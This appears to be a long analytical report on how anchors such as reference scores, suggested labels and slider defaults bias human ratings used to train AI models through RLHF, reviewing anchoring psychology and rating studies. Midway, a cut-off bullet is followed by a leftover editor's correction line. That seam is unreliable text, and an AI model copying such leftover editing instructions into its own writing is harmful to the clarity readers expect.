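# Anchoring and incentives in human ratings of AI model outputs

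## How model outputs are rated and where anchors can enter

Companies that build chatbots and other AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs. A person reads a question and one or more answers from a model, then records which answer is better or rates an answer on a scale. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this report, "rater" covers the annotators, labellers, crowdworkers and contractors who do this work.

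Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a value they have just seen or produced. Raters encounter many such values, including example scores in the instructions and labels that a model has already filled in. How the work is organised greatly affects whether these values distort the ratings and whether bonuses, review rules or training can reduce the distortion.

### One item, from prompt to reward model

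*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters saw the same output, the developer combines their judgements. The developer then uses the combined judgements to train a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they need the same labels.

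*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons of model responses. Two models from a pool of 17 each respond to a real user's prompt, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three to five raters independently read the conversation and both responses, then pick one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. A seventh option rejects both. Each rater explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web to check facts, but they may not use a language model.

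After collecting the ratings, the team drops any item for which a rater rejected both responses. For each remaining item, it keeps the three scores closest together, discards the item if those three differ by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for example, the team keeps the first three, which average 1.67, and the label is 2. The team publishes items labeled 0 but does not use them to train the reward model.

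This is a sensible defence against one careless rater. It would be a poor defence against a shared influence: if something on the screen had pulled three of the five raters the same way, the rule would keep those three and throw out the two who had resisted. (That is an inference from the rule, not an observed fault in this dataset.)

NVIDIA recruited raters through two vendors, Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts and Translated for prompts in languages other than English. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science items and work experience in software engineering for the coding items. Ratings from Scale AI's raters were mostly firm, with peaks near −2 and 2, while those from Translated's raters clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, explicitly or implicitly,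 to give stronger judgements, though they add that easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the gap.

### Formats and raters

Ratings are collected in four main formats. The most common is pairwise choice, in which raters pick the better of two responses and sometimes grade how much better it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, uses a five-option scale that includes "about the same". Ten of its raters repeated the task three days later and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but weak preferences seem easily swayed by something else on the screen. Raters can also choose among more than two responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic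 Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries each chose their favourite of four responses to each of a series of prompts.

In a ranking task, the rater puts a whole set of outputs in order. Crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) ranked sets of 13 texts, each written by a different model, after a practice round with five short texts.

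On a fixed scale, raters score one output at a time with a whole number, often from 1 to 5. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained a model to write good research questions, piloted a five-point scale. A quarter of the way through the pilot, scores had clustered at 1 and 5, so the scale was working almost as a yes-or-no question. On a free numerical scale, raters can give any number in a wide range, typically 0 to 100. Mean ratings on wide scales can be sensitive to which raters are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent raters moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

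The rating format determines how visible an anchor's effect is. A six-point shift in a rater's judgment is fully recorded on a 0-to-100 scale, but in a choice between two answers it shows only if it changes which answer the rater picks. Participants in classic anchoring experiments give numerical answers, so the results apply more directly to numerical scales than to pairwise choice, the format most reward models learn from.

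Some raters are crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and others are contractors whom a vendor recruits and manages. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, had employees and full-time interns label data during ordinary working hours. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real forum posts, used 100 university students. Some labels now come from language models, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines these with human curation. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a long review of the field, reports that most research on rater behaviour concerns crowdworkers. Crowdworkers may not behave like vetted contractors.

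### Checks, agreement and pay

Developers check ratings by planting attention checks, having supervisors re-examine samples, and using gold items, which are test items whose answers the developer has fixed in advance. *Memory-Aware* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because the response pair was incomplete, the rater had failed an attention check or the rater had behaved oddly. In *CriticEval* (2024), supervisors inspected 5% of the work and sent it back until the error rate fell below a threshold. Coyne points out that a gold item measures conformity with the developer, which makes sense if raters are standing in for the developer but much less sense if they are supposed to represent the public.

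The other common check is inter-rater agreement, or how closely raters match one another. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the rated items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Two blinded raters in *RideWay* agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, but their kappa was only 0.658 because, given how often each rater used each label, they would have agreed on about 36% of pairs by chance. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, which they attribute partly to having removed outlying scores.

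Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Beck notes that studies in favour of showing raters a pre-filled label often use agreement as evidence, but this evidence is doubtful when every rater has seen the same label.

Raters are paid in three basic ways. Flat pay, such as an hourly wage or a set fee for taking part, does not vary with the ratings. A piece rate pays per item, and a performance bonus adds money for measured quality. Beck observes that piece rates reward haste, while hourly pay rewards dawdling. A fixed fee can also depend on a minimum standard of work. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warned its Prolific raters that submissions without detailed and careful justifications could not be accepted.

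Preference data offer little on which to base a bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on paying preference raters, points out that there is typically no true label, because people may legitimately prefer different answers, and that the quality of the finished model is too delayed and noisy a signal of one rater's effort. The remaining options are gold items and agreement with other raters. If those raters have all seen the same anchor, a bonus for agreeing with them pays a rater to follow it.

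### What an anchor is

The standard demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person to get a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the true share was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in groups that received 10 and 45 in groups that received 65, even though everyone could see that the number was arbitrary. Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

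A simple way to express the strength of the pull is the anchoring weight, *w*: the share of a judgement that comes from the anchor. If

judgement = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × the person's own estimate,

then *w* = 0 means no pull and *w* = 1 means that the person copies the anchor. In the United Nations example the anchors lay 55 points apart and the medians 20, so *w* is 20/55, or about 0.36, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have given the same answer. That answer works out at about 34.

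People can anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from the result. Psychologists have since proposed other mechanisms, but the practical lesson for rating is that a rater's own earlier number can serve as an anchor.

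Both tasks are quite different from judging a chatbot. Each has a correct answer, and people in the wheel experiment had to compare the true value with the anchor before they estimated it, which raters are rarely asked to do.

### Where an anchor can appear

A checklist by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), tells people who commission crowd work to look for anchors in earlier items, in the first information on the screen, and, under a separate heading, in other people's evaluations. For model outputs the candidates are these:

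- A reference answer, meaning an example answer beside the output to be rated, often with a score attached. The score gives the rater a number to start from, and the text a standard to compare with.
- A suggested label, a score or category that a model proposes and the rater may accept or change. It saves time and money, but it can make raters too ready to accept it. How ready depends partly on the person: in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), raters with a more negative view of AI corrected suggestions more often.
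- Another rater's score, which a reviewer may see when checking a colleague's work.
- The rater's own last score. Here the direction is uncertain, since Beck reports that raters found a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, which is a push away from the previous item. Two questions about the same item can interact as well. Raters in *Too Good to Be Real?* said on one page which answer looked more human and which they preferred, under instructions to keep the two apart.
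- A scored example in the guidelines or the training course. One set of guidelines reaches every rater, so any pull from it is common to all of them.
- The starting point of a slider or form. In 

(Correction: the last bullet above breaks off in a faulty marker. Delete it and use this one.)

- The starting point of a slider or form. Crowdworkers in *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, found "N/A" preselected and could not go on until they had changed it. A default of that kind carries no value to drift towards. A slider that rests at 50 does.

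### Three questions that need separate answers

Studies of anchoring often fail to separate three questions. The first is whether the anchor moves ratings at all. An experimenter can answer this without knowing the right answer to the item being rated, by showing different anchors to randomly chosen groups and comparing their average ratings.

Anchoring with the same weight *w* can make ratings more or less accurate, depending on the anchor. Suppose an output deserves 70, a rater would have given it 60 without an anchor, and *w* is 0.3. An anchor of 80 raises the rating to 66, which is more accurate, while an anchor of 30 lowers it to 51. Measuring the effect on accuracy requires a true value, which preference data often lack.

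Independent errors tend to cancel when many raters judge many items, but a shift that raters share can survive the averaging and affect the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that the effects of stress on raters can survive averaging in this way. A shared shift may do no harm if it lowers every output's rating by the same amount, because the outputs keep their order and a reward model that learns from comparisons comes out the same.

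An experiment that randomised anchors among contractors labelling for a production reward model, one that a developer uses to train a model it releases, would answer all of these questions at once. Two searches of a large preprint archive in October 2026 found no published experiment of this kind, but they did not cover the wider web or the news, so one may exist elsewhere.

The closest studies test influences other than anchoring. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and 91% of these swaps went undetected, which is strong evidence that such preferences are loosely held. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) brought people's choices closer to the pattern the researchers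 wanted by changing only the wording of the question.

Public data cannot easily fill the gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that released datasets usually contain prompts, responses and labels, often with timestamps, but rarely what a rater had seen beforehand or how long they had been working.

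## Why a displayed number pulls a judgement

Most of the evidence that a number on the screen can shift a rating comes from psychology experiments about rivers, prices and the weight of animals. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). With an effect of that size, the average person shown a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of people shown a low one. The effect stayed large after they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

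The average effect is a poor guide to any one setting, though. An estimated 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and some kinds of anchor had little or no effect. Knowing why anchoring happens would help us guess which kinds matter on a rating screen, but psychologists still disagree about the cause.

### Measuring the pull

An effect in standard deviations depends partly on how far apart the experimenter sets the anchors. The anchoring weight *w* takes that distance into account. In symbols, the earlier formula is *y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*, where *y* is the rating, *x* the unanchored rating and *a* the anchor. Nobody can observe both *x* and *y* for one person and one output, because someone who has already rated an output cannot come to it fresh. Experimenters therefore show a high anchor to one random group and a low anchor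 to another, and calculate the anchoring index that the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995:

index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If both groups would have had the same median, *m*, without an anchor, and everyone has the same *w*, the two medians are (1 − *w*)*m* + *w* × (high anchor) and (1 − *w*)*m* + *w* × (low anchor). Subtracting the second from the first removes *m*, and dividing by the distance between the anchors leaves *w*.

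For example, if raters who see a reference score of 90 give a median of 74 and raters who see 40 give a median of 59, the index is 15/50, or 0.3. The formula also predicts a median of about 67 for a third group that sees no reference score. If that group's median is 72, the formula is too simple, perhaps because low anchors pull harder than high ones.

The index measures only the numbers that people write down, so it is the same whether raters have changed their minds about the output or changed how they use the scale. Theories of anchoring disagree about which of these changes occurs.

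### Stopping too soon

Psychologists call Tversky and Kahneman's explanation insufficient adjustment. Epley and Gilovich later added a stopping rule, in which people adjust until they reach the first value they find plausible. Since a range of values is usually plausible, people who start below it stop near the bottom, and people who start above it stop near the top. A rater who would accept anything from 60 to 80 for an answer would settle near 60 after seeing a score of 40, and near 80 after seeing 95.

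An experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, which Chapman and Johnson (1999) describe in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, suggests that adjustment cannot fully explain anchoring. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest with no anchor. The experimenters then chose a low anchor, with only 15% of the group's estimates below it, and asked new participants whether the true value was higher or lower than this anchor. Far more than 15% said lower. The anchor had shifted their view before they had any estimate to adjust.

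If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Some had two minutes for the whole task and others had no time limit. The hints had a very large effect, but the time limit barely changed that effect. High-hint estimates exceeded low-hint estimates by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another of the studies, which used classic anchoring questions, found the same pattern.

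The remaining two studies are more interesting for rating because they changed how people answered. In one, 290 people clicked on a line to estimate the distance between two cities, with the anchor marked on the line. Their estimates moved away from the anchor. For cities 411 km apart, mean estimates ranged from 609 to 650 km after a low anchor and from 415 to 453 km after a high one, depending on the time allowed. In the other, people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and then chose between the true number of "b"s and a false number closer to an anchor. Röseler and colleagues found no anchoring in these choices.

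They conclude that psychologists should discard the present version of the adjustment model, though they still think some adjustment model is the field's best hope. However, people in the city study could click only in the last two seconds of each trial, so they may have felt similar pressure whatever the time limit. Also, none of the four studies rewarded accuracy.

A slider may still anchor ratings despite the city result. In *The long and short of it*, LeBoeuf and Shafir had people reproduce a length, weight or loudness by adjusting a physical starting point. Those who worked up from a small start ended lower than those who worked down from a large one. A slider whose handle begins at 50 resembles this task, while a slider with a reference score marked on it resembles the city study. The two designs might therefore push ratings in opposite directions, so a developer would have to test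 each one.

### Thinking of evidence that fits the number

In 1997 the psychologists Strack and Mussweiler proposed that an anchor changes what comes to mind, a theory they called selective accessibility. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people think of ways the two might match, and those thoughts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. Chapman and Johnson, who hold a similar view, give the example of pricing a bus trip. A low price makes people think of hard seats and diesel fumes, and a high one of plush seats and a sound system.

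In Strack and Mussweiler's main experiment, people considered a number described as the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, then estimated the gate's height or width. The number pulled their estimates towards it only when it described the dimension they were estimating, even though height and width are both lengths. In a later experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below either 5°C or 20°C. Those given the low number were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", and those given the high number were quicker with words such as "sun".

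On this theory, a rater shown a score of 2 out of 5 would look for faults and, on finding some, would sincerely think less of the output. The rater's written explanation would change along with their score. The remedy would be to make the rater look for evidence against the displayed score. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring weakened when they prompted people to consider how the item differed from the anchor. Prompting people to consider similarities had no effect, as expected if people already look for them unprompted.

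Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified because Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate one of its key results and Bahník (2021) found that anchors do not bring matching examples to mind. Chapman and Johnson's prompts may still be useful, since a prompt can work for reasons other than the ones that led someone to try it.

### Changing what the scale means

Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that an earlier number changes how people use a scale, while their view of the object stays the same. After someone has thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so it no longer looks like a sensible answer for the weight of a giraffe. In their experiments, an earlier number changed how people used that scale but did not carry over to related judgements on similar scales. If people had come to think of the animal as lighter or heavier, those judgements should have shifted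 too.

This theory, scale distortion, seems to fit ratings even better than it fits estimates of a giraffe's weight, because a pound has a fixed meaning, whereas 70 out of 100 for helpfulness means whatever the rater takes it to mean. Two raters might think equally well of an answer. One has just seen an example scored 95, so 60 seems harsh to her and she gives 75. The other has just seen an example scored 30, so 60 seems generous to him and he gives 50. Their ratings differ by 25 points although their opinions are the same, and if a developer asked them to choose between this answer and another one, they would make the same choice.

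If scale distortion is at work, ratings made beside the same anchor may still put outputs in the right order. Trouble starts when a developer pools ratings made beside different anchors and reads the gaps between them as differences in quality. One way to check would be to follow the numerical rating with a question that does not use the scale, such as a choice between two outputs. If the anchor moves the number and leaves the choices alone, the raters have probably not changed their opinions. (Choices are also a blunter measure, so the check needs enough close pairs for a real change of opinion to show.)

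Scale distortion cannot explain everything either. If each new number resets the scale, later numbers should wipe out the effect of earlier ones. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale between seeing the anchor and giving their estimate. The original anchor still pulled the estimate, and the last number they considered before estimating made little difference. The Brandenburg Gate result is also hard for the theory to explain, because height and width share a scale.

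### Avoiding a large change

People may also stay near an anchor because moving far from it feels extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons tested this in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, which reports seven studies with 5,279 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In several of them, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game and then made their own. The last digit of each participant's phone number determined how far they could move from the expert's figure, and everyone knew the limit was arbitrary.

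In one study, 44% of participants who could move their predictions by at most 6 points moved them by the full 6, while 57% of those who could move them by up to 15 points moved them by 6 or more. The first group was less likely to move that far even though the bonus rules gave it more reason to, since a prediction at the limit also won if the true total lay beyond it.

People with a wider limit had also seen larger numbers, which might have changed what the scale meant to them and so explained this result. Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a version in which everyone saw the same row of numbers and only the clickable buttons differed. The gap grew, with 19% moving at least 5 points when the limit was 5 and 39% doing so when it was 14. In their last study, which had no limits, participants said whether they thought the true number of hits in a baseball game would fall within a certain distance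 of the expert's figure, then predicted the number themselves. Those who had considered a distance of 1 hit moved 2.82 hits from the expert's figure on average, and those who had considered 9 moved 4.03.

On this account, if a rating form suggests a 3 on a five-point scale, changing it to 5 may feel drastic because it uses all the available room, so a rater who thinks the output deserves a 5 may stop at 4. A rule that lets reviewers change a score by only one point should make even that change feel large. Lewis and colleagues do not claim to have replaced the other theories, and they allow that scale distortion may contribute when people make judgements one after another, as raters do.

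### Saving time

Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask how far a person should adjust from an anchor when thinking takes time. Each step away from the anchor takes the same amount of time but reduces the expected error by less than the step before. A sensible person stops when the next step would reduce the error too little to justify the time, which leaves the answer biased toward the anchor.

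Suppose that an anchor is 20 points from a rater's considered view, that each step of thought halves the remaining gap, and that a step is worth taking only if it removes more than 3 points. The first step removes 10 points and the second removes 5. A third would remove only 2.5, so the rater stops 5 points short, which makes *w* 0.25. If the rater is busier and wants at least 6 points from each step, only the first is worthwhile, and *w* is 0.5. (The figures are invented, and the published model is more elaborate.)

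Lieder and colleagues' model reproduces ten known features of anchoring. For example, the pull is stronger when people are less certain of the answer, and it levels off as anchors become absurd. If the model is right, piece rates should strengthen anchoring because they reward haste. Bonuses for accuracy should weaken it, but experiments with such bonuses have had mixed results.

There is little direct evidence for the account. Lieder's team later reported that people relied more on anchors when slow answers were penalized, but Röseler and colleagues question whether the task was similar enough to a normal anchoring experiment to count as evidence. In Röseler and colleagues' own work, time limits had no effect. This counts against the theory but may not refute it, because people facing a deadline can think faster without taking fewer steps.

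### Which explanations survive

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,968 people made estimates under many conditions. The experiment first appeared in *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, so the experiment and the meta-analysis are not independent. Anchoring was stronger when participants had a second task to do at the same time and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker with debiasing, when the anchor was a poorer guide to the answer, and among people who felt they knew the subject. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so moving a reference score to the previous page would probably not help raters much.

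These results best fit adjustment and a "noise" account, in which people with a vaguer sense of the answer drift further. They fit selective accessibility less well. Experiments on mental load therefore support the adjustment model, while experiments on time weaken the case for it. Even the evidence on load is disputed, because an earlier attempt by Röseler and others to replicate its effect failed. Several processes probably operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. The evidence is stronger that uncertain people are easier to move, so a displayed score is most likely to matter when the choice between outputs is close or the rater does not know the subject well.

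Expertise reduces the pull but doesn't remove it. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which estate agents and students toured a house and then valued it. The listing price influenced both groups. This task is closer to rating than most anchoring tasks are, because a rater can also see the thing being judged. The sentence a prosecutor demanded influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience, according to *Anchoring effect*, a handbook chapter by psychologists who ran the study.

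Developers also cannot simply screen out the raters who are easiest to anchor. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues) analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing tests do not reliably measure how susceptible a person is.

### Random numbers and useful ones

Many classic experiments use random numbers as anchors. People have no reason to trust these numbers, so any influence they have is clearly a mistake. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. People with higher digits tended to give later estimates of the true date, which was 451.

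Schley and Weingarten found that anchors had smaller effects, or none, when they were random or described a different kind of quantity. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The overall effect was moderate, smaller than in the early studies, and larger when the anchor was not random. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the Replication Index blog, finds at most small effects from numbers that merely happen to be nearby, and its postscript cites a published meta-analysis with the same conclusion. An item number or a countdown timer in the corner of a rater's screen is therefore probably harmless.

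A reference score or suggested label is put there for a reason and often carries information, so a rater who ignored a good one would miss useful evidence. Lieder and colleagues point out that in everyday life, people who ask whether something is above or below a certain figure usually have grounds for choosing that figure, so it makes sense to treat the question as a clue.

How much weight the suggestion deserves depends on how accurate it is. Suppose that the rater's own judgements have a typical error (standard deviation) of *s*, that the suggestions have a typical error of *t*, and that the two kinds of error are independent and centred on the truth. The weight that gives the most accurate ratings is then

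best *w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²)

With *s* = 10 and *t* = 20, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2, and it reduces the typical error from 10 to 8.9. If the rater gives the same suggestion too much weight, such as 0.5, the typical error rises to 11.2, which is worse than having no suggestion. The best weight for a random number is zero.

Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, studied informative anchors using a mobile game in which people predict real events such as flight times, temperatures and share prices. Over a month, 549 players who did not know they were in an experiment made about 13,000 predictions. Everyone saw one hint, and players could unlock a second, which differed between two random groups. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group saw the actual longest flight time in a ten-day period (6 hours 51 minutes) and the other saw the actual shortest (6 hours 23 minutes).

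The mean anchoring index was 0.61, against 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original experiment. The effect was about the same for players with good and poor records, and for regular and occasional players. The groups' predictions moved further apart as the two hints did, but the effect levelled off and players within a group began to disagree more. In twelve further questions, the second hint was an invented prediction attributed to a named member of the game's staff, and these hints had a larger effect than the facts did. Review systems that show a colleague's name beside a score may influence ratings in the same way.

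Yasseri and Reher call the players' reliance on the hints irrational, but their data don't establish this. A recent flight time is relevant to the next flight, so a sensible player would take some notice of it. We can't tell how much of the 0.61 was excessive without knowing how well the hints predicted the outcomes. Yasseri and Reher acknowledge that the hints had to be relevant to keep people playing, and that players may have valued the second hint more because they had used up a key to unlock it.

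### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Developers often have no correct answers to compare ratings with, so they check whether raters agree with each other. A small calculation shows why Beck distrusts agreement between raters who have all seen the same label.

Suppose the true quality of outputs varies with a standard deviation of 10, and each rater's own judgement is the true quality plus independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the ratings is then 100 + 100 = 200. Half of it comes from differences between outputs, so the intraclass correlation is 0.50. The correlation between one rater's scores and true quality is 100/(10 × √200), or 0.71.

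Now suppose every rater sees the same suggested score for each output, and the suggestions are unrelated to quality. The suggestions also have a standard deviation of 10, and *w* is 0.5. Each rating is now the sum of quality, noise and suggestion, each multiplied by 0.5. Each term adds 0.5² × 100 = 25 to the variance, for a total of 75. Quality and suggestion are the same for every rater of a given output, so 50 of the 75 count as differences between outputs, and the intraclass correlation rises to 50/75, or 0.67. The correlation between one rater's scores and true quality falls to 50/(10 × √75), or 0.58.

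The table adds a third case, in which the suggestions are informative because each one equals the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. It also gives the correlation between true quality and the average of several raters' ratings.

| Suggestion on screen | Agreement (intraclass correlation) | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of three raters' average | Accuracy of a very large panel's average |
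|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to quality | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| As accurate as a rater | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When the suggested ratings are worthless, even a very large panel that sees them does no better than one person who rates without them, because averaging the panel's ratings does not remove the influence of a suggestion they all saw.

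Good suggestions make a single rater more accurate, do not change the accuracy of a panel of three, and make a larger panel less accurate because all the raters now share the errors in the suggestions. Both good and worthless suggestions raise agreement, so a developer who looks only at agreement cannot tell them apart. The developer also needs gold items or a comparison group that rates the same outputs without seeing the suggestions.

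## Reference answers with a score attached

Some rating tasks deliberately show raters an anchor. In magnitude estimation, the rater sees a reference item with a score attached and scores every other item in proportion to it. If the reference has a score of 100, the rater gives 50 to an answer that seems half as good and 200 to one that seems twice as good, since the scale has no upper limit.

Psychologists developed the method in the 1950s to study how people perceive physical stimuli, and linguists later used it to measure how acceptable a sentence sounds. In these versions the reference number is often arbitrary. WebExp, a tool for running such experiments online, has participants pick the number themselves. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes a study of connecting words in which raters did the same.

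In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) applied the method to text generators and fixed the reference answer's score in advance. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured facts into sentences, and three crowdworkers rated each output. They compared a six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation, and RankME, their variant in which raters also rank the competing outputs. When workers judged one quality at a time, the intraclass correlation for naturalness was 0.12 on the six-point scale, 0.27 with magnitude estimation and 0.42 with RankME. For overall quality, it was 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68.

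Novikova and colleagues concluded that RankME makes ratings more consistent. Its advantage was less regular when workers judged all the qualities in a single task. In that setup, the six-point scale scored highest for informativeness, at 0.93 against 0.59 and 0.72. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to rank 20 systems and a baseline.

Unlike a six-point scale, magnitude estimation allows finer distinctions, has no upper limit, and shows every rater the same reference text and number. If the shared number is what raises agreement, the gain may be worth little, because raters can agree without being accurate.

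### An experiment with chatbot replies

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this suspicion with 77 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read 50 Reddit conversations and rated three replies to each, one from each of three small chatbots the team had trained on Reddit data. Workers scored each reply separately for readability (whether it was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fitted the conversation), so each worker gave 300 scores.

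The team randomly assigned workers to four groups. Two groups saw the human reply from Reddit above the chatbots' replies, with its readability and coherence both listed as 100. The other two saw neither the human reply nor its scores. Within each pair, one group answered both questions on one screen and the other on separate screens.

| Screens | Reference answer | Workers | Mean rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
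|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One | Human reply, scored 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Separate | None | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| Separate | Human reply, scored 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Ratings were closer to 100 when the reference was on the screen. With both questions on one screen, mean readability was 83.13 with the reference and 64.97 without it, and mean coherence was 62.74 with it and 52.89 without it. If the groups that saw the reference would otherwise have answered like the groups that didn't, the anchoring weight *w* is 0.34 on one screen and 0.20 on separate screens. That assumes all the groups used the same scale, which is doubtful.

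Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth, for readability on separate screens. The largest change was for coherence on separate screens, where workers without a reference barely agreed.

These agreement figures probably describe the average of a whole group rather than a single worker. The 22 workers who saw the reference on one screen score 0.921 for readability, but when Santhanam and colleagues split them in half, the two sets of 11 score only 0.86 and 0.83, as would be expected if the figure rises with the number of raters. The standard formula for averaged ratings gives a single-worker agreement of about 0.35 for the full group of 22 and 0.14 for the matching group without a reference. For coherence on separate screens, the single-worker figures are about 0.12 with the reference and 0.01 without it. The reference raised agreement, but two workers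 who had both seen it would still have disagreed a lot.

### Where the shift came from

Santhanam and colleagues also split the workers by whether they took more or less than the average time of 57 minutes. They report the subgroup sizes twice, beside the mean ratings and beside the agreement figures, but three of the four pairs are swapped between the two places. The table below uses the sizes beside the agreement figures because they reproduce the published overall mean for every group. For example, among workers who rated on one screen without a reference, 11 faster workers averaging 71.19 and 7 slower workers averaging 39.65 give the published mean of 58.92, while swapping the sizes gives 51.92.

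| Screens | Speed | Mean without reference (workers) | Mean with reference (workers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Faster | 71.19 (11) | 73.53 (11) | 2.34 |
| One | Slower | 39.65 (7) | 72.35 (11) | 32.70 |
| Separate | Faster | 61.96 (14) | 64.02 (14) | 2.06 |
| Separate | Slower | 58.75 (4) | 83.00 (5) | 24.25 |

The reference made a difference of about 2 points among the 50 faster workers, and nearly all of the effect comes from the 27 slower ones. Santhanam and colleagues take this to mean that people who spend longer on the task get anchored. But on one screen, the slower workers with a reference gave ratings much like those of everyone else who had one. The seven slower workers without a reference were the unusual group, and they gave very low ratings.

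The split by time is an imperfect comparison because workers with a reference took longer (66 minutes against 55 on one screen), so some of them may count as slow only because they had more to read. Still, the average is fragile because it depends so heavily on seven people. The same people may also explain why the paper found stronger anchoring among workers who had evaluated chatbots before. On one screen, that finding compares four experienced workers, who averaged 74.41, with five who averaged 38.36, and the pattern did not appear on separate screens.

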